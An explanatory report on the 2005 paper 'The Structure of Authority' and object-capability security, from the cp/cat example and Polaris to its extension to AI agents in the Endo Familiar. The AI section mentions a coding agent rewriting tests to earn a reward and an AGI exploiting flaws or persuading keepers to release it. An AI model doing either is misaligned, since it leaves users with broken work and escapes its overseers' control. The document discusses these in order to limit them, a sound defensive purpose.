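# "The Structure of Authority" by Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, and its extension to AI agents

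## The argument of the paper, shown by two ways of copying a file

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with which people and programs can reach which files, devices and services. Most operating systems control access by user account. Each file has a list of the accounts that may read or change it, and a program run from an account can do whatever that account can do. In *The Structure of Authority: Why Security Is Not a Separable Concern*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) argued that this arrangement gives nearly every program far more power than its work requires, and that adding a layer of security to a finished system cannot fix the problem. In their view, the least power a program needs depends on how the rest of the system specifies which things it should work on.

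Mark S. Miller worked at Hewlett Packard Labs and Johns Hopkins University, Jonathan Shapiro at Johns Hopkins, and Bill Tulloh at George Mason University. They presented the paper in October 2004 in Charleroi, Belgium, at a conference on the programming language Oz, and Springer published it in the conference volume the next year. Tulloh came to security from work on markets. Agoric, a software company that lists both him and Miller on its team, describes Tulloh as a former market manager at AMiX, an early smart-contract business, and a co-founder of the Agorics Project. *High Tech Hayekians*, by Lavoie, Baetjer and Tulloh, describes that project, which brought computer science students and economists together at George Mason from September 1989. Miller had come to the same subject from computing. His essay with Eric Drexler, *Markets and Computation*, treats integrating knowledge and coordinating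 action as a central problem for both computer science and society.

### What Solitaire needs and what it gets

The paper opens with the card game Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive the player's clicks and keystrokes, and write the score to one file that the player picks. On the common operating systems of 2004, it could do everything the player could do. An attacker who took control of it could delete the player's files, search the player's email for something to sell, or use the computer to send spam. If the game could do only the three things it needs to do, the attacker could only spoil the game or falsify the score. *Paradigm Regained*, an earlier paper by Miller and Shapiro that uses the same example, stresses that nothing malfunctions in such an attack. The operating system works as specified, and the specification correctly implements the usual approach to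 access control, which is where Miller and Shapiro locate the flaw.

A program's *authority* is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through other programs that act for it. A *permission* is a direct right to use a resource, which is only part of authority. In Miller and Shapiro's illustration, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not, but Alice sends Bob copies of the text, so Bob has the authority to read it. Alan Karp gave a shorter example in a mailing-list exchange (Nicol, Karp and Miller 2026), in which anyone with permission to call a service that updates a database on request has the authority to make that update. A component can also have a permission without the authority. Koepe (2019), in *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems*, gives a toy program in which one component has direct access to another but contains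 no working code to change it.

Under the *principle of least authority*, or POLA, each component gets the authority its task needs and no more. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a "principle of least privilege" in 1975, but Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro found it unclear whether "privilege" meant permission or authority. They chose authority because the damage an attacker can do includes whatever other programs will do at the attacker's request.

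A user who wanted to hold Solitaire to this rule had three options, and "The Structure of Authority" finds fault with all of them. Solitaire could run as an ordinary application, with all of the user's authority. It could run as an applet, a small program with almost no authority, but then it could not even offer to save the score in a file of the player's choice. Or it could run in a sandbox, with a fixed set of rights that someone writes down before the program starts, perhaps in a policy file. But the least authority a program needs changes as it runs, and whoever writes the policy does not know in advance what it will be. Some sandboxes let the user add rights along the way, but this leads to what the paper calls "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes". The paper offers no user study to support that last complaint, though most people who have used such a system will recognize it.

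The ordinary application has *ambient* authority, which it holds only because of who runs it, without anyone passing it along for the task. The paper describes this condition but does not use the word "ambient". *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from the security company Semgrep, credits the term to Miller and Dean Tribble.

### Two commands with one result

The central example comes from Unix, where a user types commands to a program called the shell and the shell starts other programs. Here is one way to copy a file:

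`cp foo.txt bar.txt`

The shell starts the program `cp` and passes it two strings, "foo.txt" and "bar.txt", without opening either file. `cp` then calls the operating system to open foo.txt for reading and bar.txt for writing. The operating system looks up the names among the user's files, checks that the user's account has permission to open them, and opens them for `cp`.

The other way looks like this:

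`cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`

The two angle brackets are instructions to the shell. The shell looks up both names, opens foo.txt for reading and bar.txt for writing, and then starts `cat` with the two open files attached. `cat` receives them as *file descriptors*, numbers that stand for open files and work only inside that one running program. It reads from one, writes to the other, and never handles a file name.

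Suppose each program is limited to the least authority it needs. `cat` could lose every right to open files and this command would still work, because the rights to read foo.txt and write bar.txt come with the request. `cp`, however, can open foo.txt only if it already has the right to do so. Since the next user may type any other name, `cp` must already be able to read and write every file that its user could name. Its least authority therefore covers the user's whole file system, and a policy that left out any file would break `cp` for that file.

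A guard could read the command line before `cp` starts and allow access to only the two files named in it. But the guard would have to interpret the names and options exactly as `cp` would, so it would be doing for `cp` what the shell already does for `cat`.

"The Structure of Authority" points out that on a real Unix machine both programs run with all of the user's authority. The comparison concerns how much of it each could give up and still do its job. That depends on how the program is called. With the command `cat foo.txt`, without the bracket, `cat` opens the file by name and, like `cp`, needs the user's authority to do so. Unix has long had both ways of granting access, by account and by descriptor, and Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro thought it ironic that its documentation presents only the first as access control. Miller and Shapiro had concluded earlier that removing access by account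 would do more to improve the system than elaborating access by descriptor.

The shell still holds all of the user's authority, so if an attacker corrupts it, limiting `cat`'s access does not protect the user. The shell is part of the user's *trusted computing base* (TCB), the part of a system whose failure can compromise everything else in it. Passing open files makes the TCB smaller by removing `cat`, but the shell remains in it.

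### Names that carry rights

*Designation* is the act of saying which thing is meant, by typing a name, clicking on an icon or passing a reference. With `cp`, the user's command designates the file and the user's account supplies the right to use it, but the two are combined only when the program tries to open the file. With `cat`, the program receives both together. A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both designates a thing and gives the right to use it.

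Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explained why account lists cannot do this. An access control list is stored with the file and names the users who may open it. A program needs a separate way to refer to the file, which requires a shared set of names, and those names carry no rights. A capability points from the program to the file, so it can both identify the file and grant access to it. They also observed that every list-based system they knew of listed accounts rather than individual running programs, because programs start and stop too often for anyone to keep the lists current. A single run of `cp` therefore has no entry of its own that an administrator could restrict.

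The *object-capability model* applies the rule inside programs. An object in this sense is a bundle of data and code that other objects use by sending it messages, and a *reference* is the value through which one object can reach and use another. In the model, objects affect each other only through references they hold, so references are the only access rights. An object B can come to hold a reference to an object C in these ways:

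- a third object that already has references to both sends B a message containing the reference to C;
- B creates C;
- whoever creates B supplies the reference at that moment;
- B held the reference when the analysis began.

The message case works like the `cat` command, with a direct reference in place of the open file. Two groups of objects with no reference between them can therefore never become connected. Most programming languages break the rule somewhere. Miller and Shapiro excluded C++, because it lets a program turn a number into a pointer, and Java and Smalltalk, because their shared static variables let objects influence each other without a reference. Miller's own language, E, was designed to follow the rule.

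### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

The danger in `cp` is that an attacker might corrupt it. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a program that did damage while working exactly as its programmers had written it. Hardy had seen the incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and Semgrep dates it to 1977. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro thank Hardy for first drawing their attention to the link between knowledge and authority in computing.

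Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the language, in a SYSX file called STAT, so they had given it a licence to write in that directory. The directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. When a user typed (SYSX)BILL as the name of the debugging file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

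Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse names in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not have that name yet when the programmers wrote the code, and some users had legitimate access to it. It could refuse the name BILL, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added an operation that let a program choose between the user's authority and its own. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for a program to open a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

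A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which to use for which file. It had the same fault as `cp`, which receives only a file's name and acts on it with whatever authority the program already has. `cp` has only its user's authority, so a mistaken name does no more than the user could have done anyway. The compiler acted for two parties, so a name supplied by one could harm the other. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the user supplies a capability for the output file. A user without access to BILL has no capability for it and so cannot supply one.

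Capabilities do not prevent every trick of this kind. Koepe's survey reports that Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved this. If the compiler held capabilities for both STAT and BILL, for example, and chose between them based on something in the user's source code, a user could still steer it to the wrong file.

### Why a policy written beforehand grants too much

The general argument behind these examples is short enough to set out in steps.

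1. The least authority a program needs depends on the task it has to perform.
2. The task becomes known only when someone makes a request, whether a person at a screen or one object sending a message to another.
3. A policy that somebody writes separately and beforehand must therefore allow for every request that might come.
4. So it grants more than any actual request needs.

The remedy follows from the second step. A request has to designate the thing it concerns, and if that designation also carries the right to use the thing, the program gets the access it needs when it needs it. "The Structure of Authority" describes two working systems, CapDesk and Polaris, that do this when a user double-clicks on a file.

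"The Structure of Authority" allows for exceptions to step 2. A mail program needs the same outgoing mail server every day, so the paper would have the user grant that access once, by fixed configuration. The paper also concedes that policy files may work reasonably well for the authority a component receives when it starts. The argument applies where needs vary with requests, as they do for anything that opens documents.

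The paper also draws on economics, which is Tulloh's background. Friedrich Hayek argued that no single planner has the knowledge needed to coordinate everyone's plans, because that knowledge is local to the people who act on it. "The Structure of Authority" applies this to software. To allocate least authority from the centre, someone would have to understand the duties of every component at every level, from whole applications down to single objects, but the reason for a request is available only within the component that makes it. The paper also takes from Herbert Simon the observation that complex systems tend to consist of subsystems nested within subsystems, each containing little information about the inner workings of the others. It proposes that access should be as sparse as this information already is. *Institutions as Abstraction Boundaries* (Tulloh and Miller, 2006) makes the comparison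 in the opposite direction, using software to explain markets. Shop fronts and standard contracts work like well-made interfaces in a program, because they let people use what lies behind them without knowing how it works.

The `cp` example does not depend on Hayek's argument, which concerns knowledge that exists but is scattered. In the example, the missing knowledge does not exist yet, since even a policy writer who understood every line of `cp` would not know which file a user will name tomorrow. Hayek's argument matters more for the inside of large programs, where one reviewer could in principle read all the code and work out what authority each part should have. It is plausible that nobody can do this in practice, but the paper supports that claim only by analogy, without any measurement.

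"The Structure of Authority" also limits its thesis in a way that its subtitle doesn't show. Edsger Dijkstra had recommended that people reason about a complex system by temporarily considering one concern apart from the others. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro accept this for security, as they do for correctness, but they reject allocating access rights separately from designing and building the system. "One cannot make a system more modular by adding a modularity module", they write, and they think the same of security. Good programmers already let each part of a program know only what it needs to know, and POLA adds that what each part can do should be limited in the same way.

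If that is right, the discipline should help even where security is no concern, and people who have built such systems report that it does. *The Structure of Authority* mentions programmers who kept to it out of preference and found the resulting code more modular and easier to maintain. Hardy had expected capabilities to use up most of the computer's storage, but found that the systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists. *Policy as Types* (2013) quotes Brendan Eich of Mozilla as saying that whenever Firefox's developers departed from the object-capability approach, they regretted it because of security bugs and the overhead of checking access. These reports all come from people who had chosen the approach, and none of them ran a controlled comparison.

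### Whether the policy should be written down somewhere else

Most of the `cp` example is undisputed. The more serious objection came from researchers who favour object-capabilities and had tried to work out what a given program guarantees. Drossopoulou and Noble (2013), in *The Need for Capability Policies*, objected that a program in this style has a security policy, but only implicitly. The code that enforces security is mixed with the code that does the program's work, and each rule is scattered across the program.

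Drossopoulou and Noble use the example of a small electronic currency that Miller had published with two colleagues in 2000. A mint creates purses, and people pay each other by moving money between purses of the same mint. The currency has six rules, including that only someone who holds the mint can change the total amount of money, and that nobody can affect the balance of a purse they do not have. In a version of about twenty lines, written in a restricted form of Java, no line states the rule about the total. The rule depends on a check in the deposit operation, on the words `private` and `final` in several declarations, and on how two other operations set up a new purse. They point out that a programmer could add an innocent-looking operation by which a purse returns its mint, which would let anyone with a purse create money. The version in E has the same weakness in another place.

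Drossopoulou and Noble want a *capability policy*, a specification of which objects to trust and which capabilities each object can reach, in a form that someone can check against the code. Ordinary specifications mostly state sufficient conditions, for example that if two purses share a mint, a deposit moves the money. Security also needs necessary conditions, which they call "deny" policies, for example that the total amount of money can change only if someone uses the mint. Such a condition must hold for the whole program, including code that strangers add later, so attaching it to one operation is not enough.

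This contradicts the 2005 paper less than it appears to. A specification of this sort records what the distribution of references should achieve and grants no rights itself. Considering it apart from the rest of the program is the kind of separation that Dijkstra recommended and Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro accept. Their argument from knowledge doesn't apply to it either. "Only the holder of the mint can change the total" covers every purse and every payment, so its writer need not know who will pay whom, whereas the writer of a policy for `cp` would have to name the files. Drossopoulou and Noble themselves call capability policies "a necessary adjunct" to reasoning about such programs, and Miller later co-wrote with them *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), which aimed to make the two terms formally precise.

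The objection does weaken a more optimistic reading of the paper, on which good modular design provides security more or less by itself, because the leaking purse is tidy code by most standards. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro did warn that knowing the rules of chess is different from knowing how to play, but they gave programmers no way to check a design. Later work tried to provide one. *Holistic Specifications for Robust Programs* (2020) introduced Chainmail, a language for stating such necessary conditions. In one example, a safe holds a treasure, and the specification requires that if the treasure is ever gone, some object outside the safe's own code already had access to the secret that opens the safe. The specification is separate from the program, and the program's references still grant all the authority.

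*Declarative Policies for Capability Control* comes closer to real disagreement. It adds policies that state which components may use a capability, and it enforces them with contracts, which are checks that accompany the capability as the program runs. An object may therefore hold a reference and still be unable to use it. These contracts can only take authority away, so the passing of references still limits what any component can get. But whoever writes a policy has to judge which components will have good reason to use the capability, and where that depends on requests nobody has made yet, the policy has the same problem as the sandbox for Solitaire.

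## A desktop on which each program gets only what it needs

The `cat` command follows least authority for one program and one request. In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro try to apply the same principle to all of an organisation's computing, at four levels: the people, the programs each person runs, the modules that make up a program, and the objects inside a module. For the first three levels they draw *access matrices*, grids with a row for each person or thing that can act and a column for each thing worth protecting. They use these grids to record authority instead of permissions, which access matrices normally record.

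### Barb's programs and Doug's

At the top level, Alan, Barb and Doug each have an account on their employer's system. An administrator decides what Alan's account can reach, and Barb gives him access to some of her own files because they are working together. If an attacker tricks Alan into revealing his password, the attacker can damage only what Alan's account can reach. Ordinary operating systems handle this level well because they developed to serve organisations, which had worried about who should have access to what long before computers.

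One level down, Barb opens a spreadsheet called killer.xls in Excel. The operating system treats whatever Excel does as what Barb wants, although she wrote neither Excel nor the spreadsheet. It treats her browser and mail program the same way, so every cell in her part of the grid is filled. As with Solitaire, one exploitable bug in Excel exposes everything she can reach, even if the operating system, the administrator and Barb do everything right. All her programs are part of her trusted computing base. If she enables macros, which are small programs stored inside documents, her documents are part of it too.

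Doug does the same work but starts his programs through two other systems. *CapDesk* is a desktop written in E that runs *caplets*, programs written in E for it. *Polaris*, a prototype from HP Labs, restricts ordinary Windows XP programs such as Excel. *Robust Composition* (Miller 2006), a doctoral thesis that reworks the paper, credits Marc Stiegler as the creator and main developer of both. Both systems existed, but "The Structure of Authority" combines them for the sake of the story and notes that nobody had yet integrated them.

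CapDesk runs in Doug's account with all of his authority, since it can't grant access that it lacks. A flaw in CapDesk would therefore hurt Doug as much as a flaw in Excel hurts Barb, but the programs he starts through CapDesk no longer carry that risk. Any program he installs or starts in the old way still gets all of his authority, and if it corrupts his account, CapDesk's protections are worthless. Doug also depends on the operating system to keep accounts apart. Otherwise, Barb's programs could reach his files no matter what he ran on his own desktop.

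### Choosing a file is also granting it

On an ordinary computer, the "open file" dialog box belongs to the program that displays it. The user picks a name, and the program opens the file with the user's authority, much as `cp` does. CapDesk and Polaris give this job to a separate process called the PowerBox, which can reach all of the user's files. Stiegler, Karp and colleagues (2006), in *Polaris*, describe what happens on Windows:

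1. Doug clicks "File Open" in Excel.
2. Polaris detects the dialog box and replaces it with one from the PowerBox.
3. Doug selects killer.xls.
4. Polaris makes that one file available to the running copy of Excel.

Doug makes the same clicks as Barb. He isn't asked separately whether Excel may read the file, because choosing the file grants that permission. Double-clicking a file's icon works the same way. A program also needs some things whatever the request, such as its own code, fonts and temporary files. Polaris grants access to those once, when the user sets the program up.

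Windows XP had no capabilities for files, so Polaris imitated them with accounts. It runs each restricted program in its own account, which has very few rights. When Doug opens a file in Excel, Polaris copies it into a folder that this account can use, and a small program called a synchronizer keeps the copy and the original the same. Excel then has authority to change the original, through the synchronizer, but no permission to do so. Stiegler and colleagues had practical reasons for copying the file instead of giving the program access to the original. Word, for example, writes temporary files next to the document, so editing in place would have required access to the whole folder. A computer crash also stops the synchronizer and so ends the program's authority, whereas a changed access list would stay changed.

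All this works only if Doug himself makes the choice. Windows let any program send simulated mouse and keyboard events to any window, so a corrupted program could manipulate one that had more authority. The first release of Polaris didn't prevent this. The second did, but it used a Windows feature that also stopped people from copying and pasting text, which the developers then had to work around. A macro virus might also open a dialog box on top of another program's window, so that the user picks a file for the wrong program. To guard against this, Polaris shows a name that the user has chosen for each restricted program in the title bar of its windows.

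The same idea works for typed commands. ERights, the website of the E project, lists a Unix shell by Mark Seaborn in which typing a file's name after a command gives the program access to that file.

### Polaris in use

From June 2005, 15 people at HP Labs, ten elsewhere in the company and some outsiders used the first release of Polaris. Stiegler and colleagues report that most of them hardly noticed it. One executive worked with it for several days before the developers told him it was on his machine. Viruses ran inside restricted programs, but the damage users reported stayed within the restricted accounts. People who always browsed through Polaris found little or no spyware.

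This is decent evidence that people can work under such restrictions without a stream of security questions, which sandboxes had not allowed. It is much weaker evidence about protection, because the developers collected the reports themselves from a few dozen people at most, there was no comparison group, and the viruses came from the open internet rather than from anyone trying to defeat Polaris. Shostack saw the system at a trade show and wrote in *Cool Tech At RSA* that it looked "like a winner", but he also pointed readers to a mailing-list discussion of attacks on how it isolated programs.

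Polaris's developers listed its failures. Many games didn't work, nor did the encryption program PGP. Polaris didn't limit network access, so a virus in Excel could still send the open spreadsheet to a competitor. It also handled linked files badly, such as a spreadsheet that takes figures from a second one. This problem is more fundamental than the others because the user has chosen only the first file. The second is named inside the first, possibly by a stranger, so Polaris has no click to interpret as consent. Stiegler and colleagues said they had a solution that wasn't ready for the release, and they described the general task as finding some act of designation that could carry the permission.

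HP had no plans in 2006 to sell Polaris, but the Cambridge Computer Laboratory began building a PowerBox dialog box for the Unix desktop KDE. The work was part of Capsicum, the laboratory's project for restricting Unix programs with capabilities.

### Modules inside a program

Polaris can restrict Excel from outside, but it can't make Excel divide the authority it receives among its modules. Every module can do whatever Excel can do, so nothing would stop the square root routine from overwriting killer.xls.

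To show that a caplet can do better, Stiegler wrote the *DarpaBrowser*, a web browser that can display pages with a plug-in that may be malicious. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded the browser and sponsored a 2002 security review by David Wagner and Dean Tribble. According to ERights, they examined release 0.8.12 of E, which included CapDesk and the browser. They concluded that the task was "at or beyond the state of the art in security". They called the experiment a real success and found E's architecture promising because it made it easier to build boundaries between components that distrust each other, but they said many questions remained open.

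The review's favourable verdict was on the design and doesn't show that the browser had no security holes. Tribble was also not a complete outsider, since he had contributed code to E before the review. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro called the browser a proof of concept that was not yet practical.

A member of the team behind Chromium, the open-source core of Google's browser, later questioned the goal itself. In Tom's Hardware's *Exclusive Interview*, he said that the DarpaBrowser tries to limit the harm that a corrupted display component can do while the user is viewing a non-malicious page. He argued that this makes the privileged part of the browser as complex as the display component, and that it isn't clear how much security it adds. The objection also applies outside browsers. Moving authority from one component to another helps only if the second is less likely to fail, and a component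 that has to interpret everything another one does may be no safer.

*The Structure of Authority* explains the third level with a hypothetical email program called CapMail. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro chose email because it was the worst case they had found among programs that ordinary people use. An email program needs the address book, the encryption keys and the network all at once. Doug has to trust CapMail's programmers with all three. But those programmers didn't write every line themselves, and they have no reason to trust each library they borrowed with all three. The encryption library, for example, doesn't need the address book.

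CapDesk would give a single startup module everything CapMail is allowed to use. That module should do almost nothing except load the other modules and give each one its share. It is CapMail's trusted computing base, just as CapDesk is the desktop's. If a message arrived with a caplet attached, CapMail would have CapDesk launch the caplet, which would start with only what Doug chose to give it. The DarpaBrowser already launched downloaded caplets this way.

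### How one object comes to know another

The lowest level consists of individual objects, where the rules are exact. The paper names the four ways an object B can come to hold a reference to an object C: *introduction*, when a third object sends B the reference in a message; *parenthood*, when B creates C; *endowment*, when B's creator supplies the reference; and *initial conditions*, when B held the reference from the start.

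"The Structure of Authority" concludes that "only connectivity begets connectivity". Suppose two groups of objects start with no references between them, and each new object belongs to its creator's group. An introduction can't link the groups, because it needs an object that already has references into both. Parenthood gives the creator a reference to the new object, which is in the same group. Endowment gives the new object references that its creator already holds, and these also stay within the group. Initial conditions apply only at the start, so the groups remain unconnected. If one object does have references into both groups, they can interact only as far as that object allows, so a reviewer can examine that object to see how they might interact.

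The argument fails if there is even one exception. If any object can read and write a global variable, one group can leave a reference there and the other can pick it up, although nothing introduced them. The argument also fails if a program can turn a number into a reference, or if a newly loaded module has access that whoever loaded it did not supply. Older libraries tend to assume that these things are possible. The E programmers handled such libraries with a method they called *taming*, which limits what a library offers to the rest of the program. "The Structure of Authority" claims only that taming gave some confidence under some circumstances, and taming does not subdivide authority within the library.

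A table in *The Structure of Authority* pairs familiar advice about writing software with the corresponding security rule. "Omit needless coupling" becomes "omit needless vulnerability", and information hiding becomes POLA. The advice to avoid global variables becomes a ban on changeable global state, although objects may still share changeable state through references they hold. This last security rule is much stricter than the advice it corresponds to, for the reason given in the argument about groups. A program can still be good with one sensible exception to the style advice, but a single exception to the security rule can connect everything.

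### Whether the savings multiply

The paper's most ambitious claim is that the shares of the attack surface POLA removes at each of the four levels combine to give a "multiplicative reduction" in overall exposure. "The Structure of Authority" adapts the idea of an attack surface from Michael Howard, Jon Pincus and Jeannette Wing, who added up a system's opportunities for attack and weighted each by how exploitable it was. In the access matrix, each row is as tall as the chance that someone corrupts that person or program, and each column is as wide as the damage from abusing that asset. The filled area measures the risk, which is calculated by multiplying each row's chance of corruption by the total damage possible from the assets within reach, then adding up the rows.

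In an example invented for this report, a user has three programs, each with a 2% chance of corruption, and four assets worth 10 each.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every program can reach all four assets | 3 × 0.02 × 40 | 2.4 |
| Each program can reach one asset | 3 × 0.02 × 10 | 0.6 |
| Each program has four equally risky modules, and one of them holds the asset | 3 × 0.005 × 10 | 0.15 |
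| A desktop manager with a 0.1% chance of corruption can reach everything | 0.001 × 40 | 0.04, in addition |

The changes in the second and third rows each cut the loss to a quarter, so together they reduce it sixteenfold. Including the desktop manager brings the total to 0.19, so the overall reduction from 2.4 is about thirteenfold.

The third row depends on the most generous assumptions. It divides the program's 2% risk evenly among the modules, but attackers get in where a program handles material from strangers. If the module that reads incoming files also holds the asset, the asset is still exposed to nearly all of the risk and the loss stays near 0.6. The row also assumes that a corrupted module cannot get the module holding the asset to misuse it, as the user at Tymshare did with the compiler. And it leaves out the startup module, which holds the asset before passing it on. If that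 were one of the four equally risky modules, two of them would have access and the loss would be 0.3.

Old programs also limit the gain in safety. If one of the three programs is Excel, Polaris can move it from the first row to the second but no further. Excel then contributes 0.2 and the two caplets 0.05 each, for a total of 0.3, twice the total for three caplets. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro expected people to replace old programs one at a time and to become safer with each replacement.

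The example also treats each asset as harmful by itself, but the danger often comes from combining assets. A stolen address book does little damage until it is sent over the network. A program like CapMail needs both the address book and the network, so it can't be limited to one of them, but separating its modules could reduce the risk by more than the amount calculated in the example.

Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro left their matrices without numbers because the knowledge needed to fill them in was "largely inaccessible", a point Miller repeated in the thesis. They had no estimate of how likely anyone was to corrupt Excel, or of how much of that risk came from each module. The multiplication is sound reasoning about nested systems, but nobody had measured the size of its effect in a real one.

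The desktop manager's 0.04 follows from the design, not from the assumptions about modules. CapDesk must be able to reach everything it may have to hand out, so dividing the programs more finely never reduces its share. If the objects inside each module brought another fourfold reduction, the three programs together would account for a little under 0.04, and the manager would become the larger risk. After that, the only worthwhile improvement would be to make the manager smaller and cleaner, as "The Structure of Authority" recommends for any trusted computing base.

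## AI agents that are handed references instead of passwords

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, read files and send messages. It decides what to do as it carries out a task, so its needs are even harder to list beforehand than those of `cp`. The easy way to set one up is to run it from the user's account or give it the user's passwords, but it then has as much excess authority as Barb's copy of Excel. The alternative is to pass it references one at a time, as the task requires them.

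### How the argument reached AI

Miller's 2006 thesis, *Robust Composition*, extended the argument of "The Structure of Authority" to components that run at the same time on different machines and may harm one another. The thesis dealt with ordinary programs, but its method depends only on which references a component holds, not on the component's goals or intelligence, so Miller could later apply it to AI with little change.

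Ten years after the thesis, Miller and Tulloh (2016), in *The Elements of Decision Alignment*, compared how people get other people to carry out requests with how programmers get software to do so. Calling anyone or anything that receives a request an "agent", they sorted the techniques into explaining the request, limiting the agent's rights, setting incentives, inspecting the agent beforehand, monitoring it afterwards and relying on its reputation. They put machine learning under incentives, because such a system changes its behaviour to optimise a measure that somebody supplies, and noted that this measure may be only a proxy for what the person wants. The article contains little else about AI, and Tulloh did not co-write the two later works in which Miller took the subject further.

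Miller and Tulloh propose designing rights and incentives together. The most dangerous acts open to an agent are those that harm the person and benefit the agent. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent could earn the reward by rewriting the tests, leaving the company with a broken program. If the agent can read the tests but not change them, it can't do this, although it can still write bad code. Miller and Tulloh call this "practical POLA". They agree that "perfect" POLA, which would allow the agent only what the person knows how to ask for, is too hard to achieve. Practical POLA helps only where the harmful act needs a right that the task doesn't, so it can't stop an agent that has to write to customers from writing something misleading.

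In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann define "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as AI that surpasses people at every intellectual task. They argue that a world safe from AGI would already have to be safe from cyber attack, because an AGI could often find any remaining flaws and invent ways to exploit them. In their view, most of the necessary techniques, including capabilities, have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, and a formally secure system is secure against any attacker, however intelligent. Their main example is seL4, an operating system core with a mathematical proof of its security, which had also withstood a full-scale trial attack.

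Peterson and colleagues leave several problems to be solved by other means. The proof assumes that the hardware matches its description, but a manufacturer could have built in a trap door. They worry more about adoption, because they think a protection that costs even 3% extra is unlikely to spread. Limiting access also does not change what an agent gains by misbehaving. They found it implausible that an AGI could talk its keepers into releasing it, but could not rule it out.

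Their point about intelligence holds for permissions but not for authority. A proof can guarantee that an agent never opens a file it has no reference to. But if two agents have the same permission to send messages, the cleverer one can get other programs and people to do more for it.

The same three people developed these ideas in a book, *Gaming the Future*. Its chapter on computer security recommends building new systems on object capabilities and confining older software inside them. It repeats the argument that reductions in risk at nested levels multiply, but concedes that nobody knows how to quantify the risks. The chapter on AI, the Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, supposes that computer security has been solved and considers what would still be missing. It proposes a world of many AI systems with different goals that keep each other in check, much as the branches of a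 government do. It also calls for incentives and monitoring, because access limits alone don't address an agent that benefits from doing harm. Peterson and colleagues add that such a world would keep serving people only if they had something to trade, which would have to be capital once their skills had lost their value.

Miller has also spoken about AI without Tulloh and Shapiro. The Foresight Institute's summary of one talk presents object capabilities as a way to secure dealings among AI systems and mentions usable security and informed consent among the challenges. Both are problems of the user interface, which the Endo Familiar tries to provide.

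### One directory and a program to narrow it

In April 2026, the Decentralized Cooperation Foundation demonstrated the Familiar, a prototype for managing what AI agents and applications may use. It is built on Endo, a framework for running JavaScript programs under object-capability rules. Miller put the Familiar in the same family as CapDesk when replying to Karp (2026) in *Comparing capability systems*.

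In the demonstration, the agent starts with one capability, which lets it read a document of instructions. It can't search the user's files because it has no reference that would let it. An earlier plan, *Create Endo AI Agent Capp*, went further. In that plan, the application has to request even the network address and access key of the language model it runs on. Kris Kowal, the Familiar's technical lead, published the plan on GitHub as kriskowal.

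The user then gives the agent a reference to one directory. On an ordinary system, a program that knows where a directory is can use `..` to reach the one above it, and repeat this up to the top of the disk. The agent's reference doesn't allow this, so the agent can work only with what is inside the directory.

Choosing a directory determines which files the agent gets but not what it may do with them. Karp recalls that Marc Stiegler, who built CapDesk, once ran into this problem with a text editor. The editor had separate tabs for editing, reading and appending, and its "Share" button passed on the rights of whichever tab was open. People accidentally shared the right to edit, and the fix was to require an extra click.

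In the Familiar, the agent writes a small program that turns the directory into a read-only view of itself. In simplified JavaScript, such a program could look like this:

```
const readOnlyView = (directory) => ({
  list: () => directory.list(),
  read: (name) => directory.readText(name)
});
```

The program takes a directory and returns a new object with two operations. Each passes a request on to the directory, and neither can write to it. Whoever receives the new object can't access the directory directly, because JavaScript hides a function's variables from code outside the function.

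After a review, the program runs in a *compartment*, an enclosed environment where code can use only what it is given, and returns the narrower capability. If the program is given only the directory, the worst it can do is damage that directory. The reviewer still has to read the code carefully. If the "read-only" view had a third operation that opened subdirectories by returning whatever the original directory returned, anyone with the view could write in those subdirectories. This is the same kind of mistake as the purse that returned its mint, and it looks just as harmless. Kowal's plan leaves the review to the user, who would be asked to approve each piece of model-written code before it runs. Few users can judge such code, and TACIT, another 2026 system, has a compiler check it instead.

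Making the view doesn't reduce the agent's own authority if the agent keeps the original directory. The benefit is that someone can then give another program the view instead of the directory.

A month before the demonstration, Karp was helping to write a specification for delegating permissions to, by and between AI agents. One way to restrict a capability is a *caretaker*, an object that receives requests for a resource and passes on only some of them. Karp pointed out that nobody knows beforehand which caretakers an agent will need, because it develops its strategy along the way. He added that an agent might be able to write any caretaker it needs. The read-only view is a working example. It also addresses the 2005 paper's criticism of policies written too early, because the restriction is created only when someone needs it.

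### Private names and other people's machines

People can't read or remember references, so the Familiar lets users choose their own names for capabilities, called *petnames*. A petname has meaning only in its owner's list, whereas a Unix file name means the same thing to every program in the account. If a user calls a directory "taxes", an agent that learns the name still can't reach the directory unless the user passes it the reference, and the agent may then use a different name for it. The window titles in Polaris used the same idea.

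In the demonstration, one directory comes from another machine. Miller explains that Endo can do this because it combines a restricted form of JavaScript with a network protocol that carries references between computers. The agent can use the remote directory as it would a local one. But whoever controls a machine controls every object on it, so a user who sends a capability to someone else's machine makes it available to whatever runs there.

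Miller also points out that in live protocols like these, the receiver knows who sent a request but can't prove it to anyone else, as it could with signed certificates. He thinks such proof is useful in some cases and its absence is useful in others. For agents that act across companies, a record that stands up in a dispute seems worth having, and Karp expected his group to settle on certificates.

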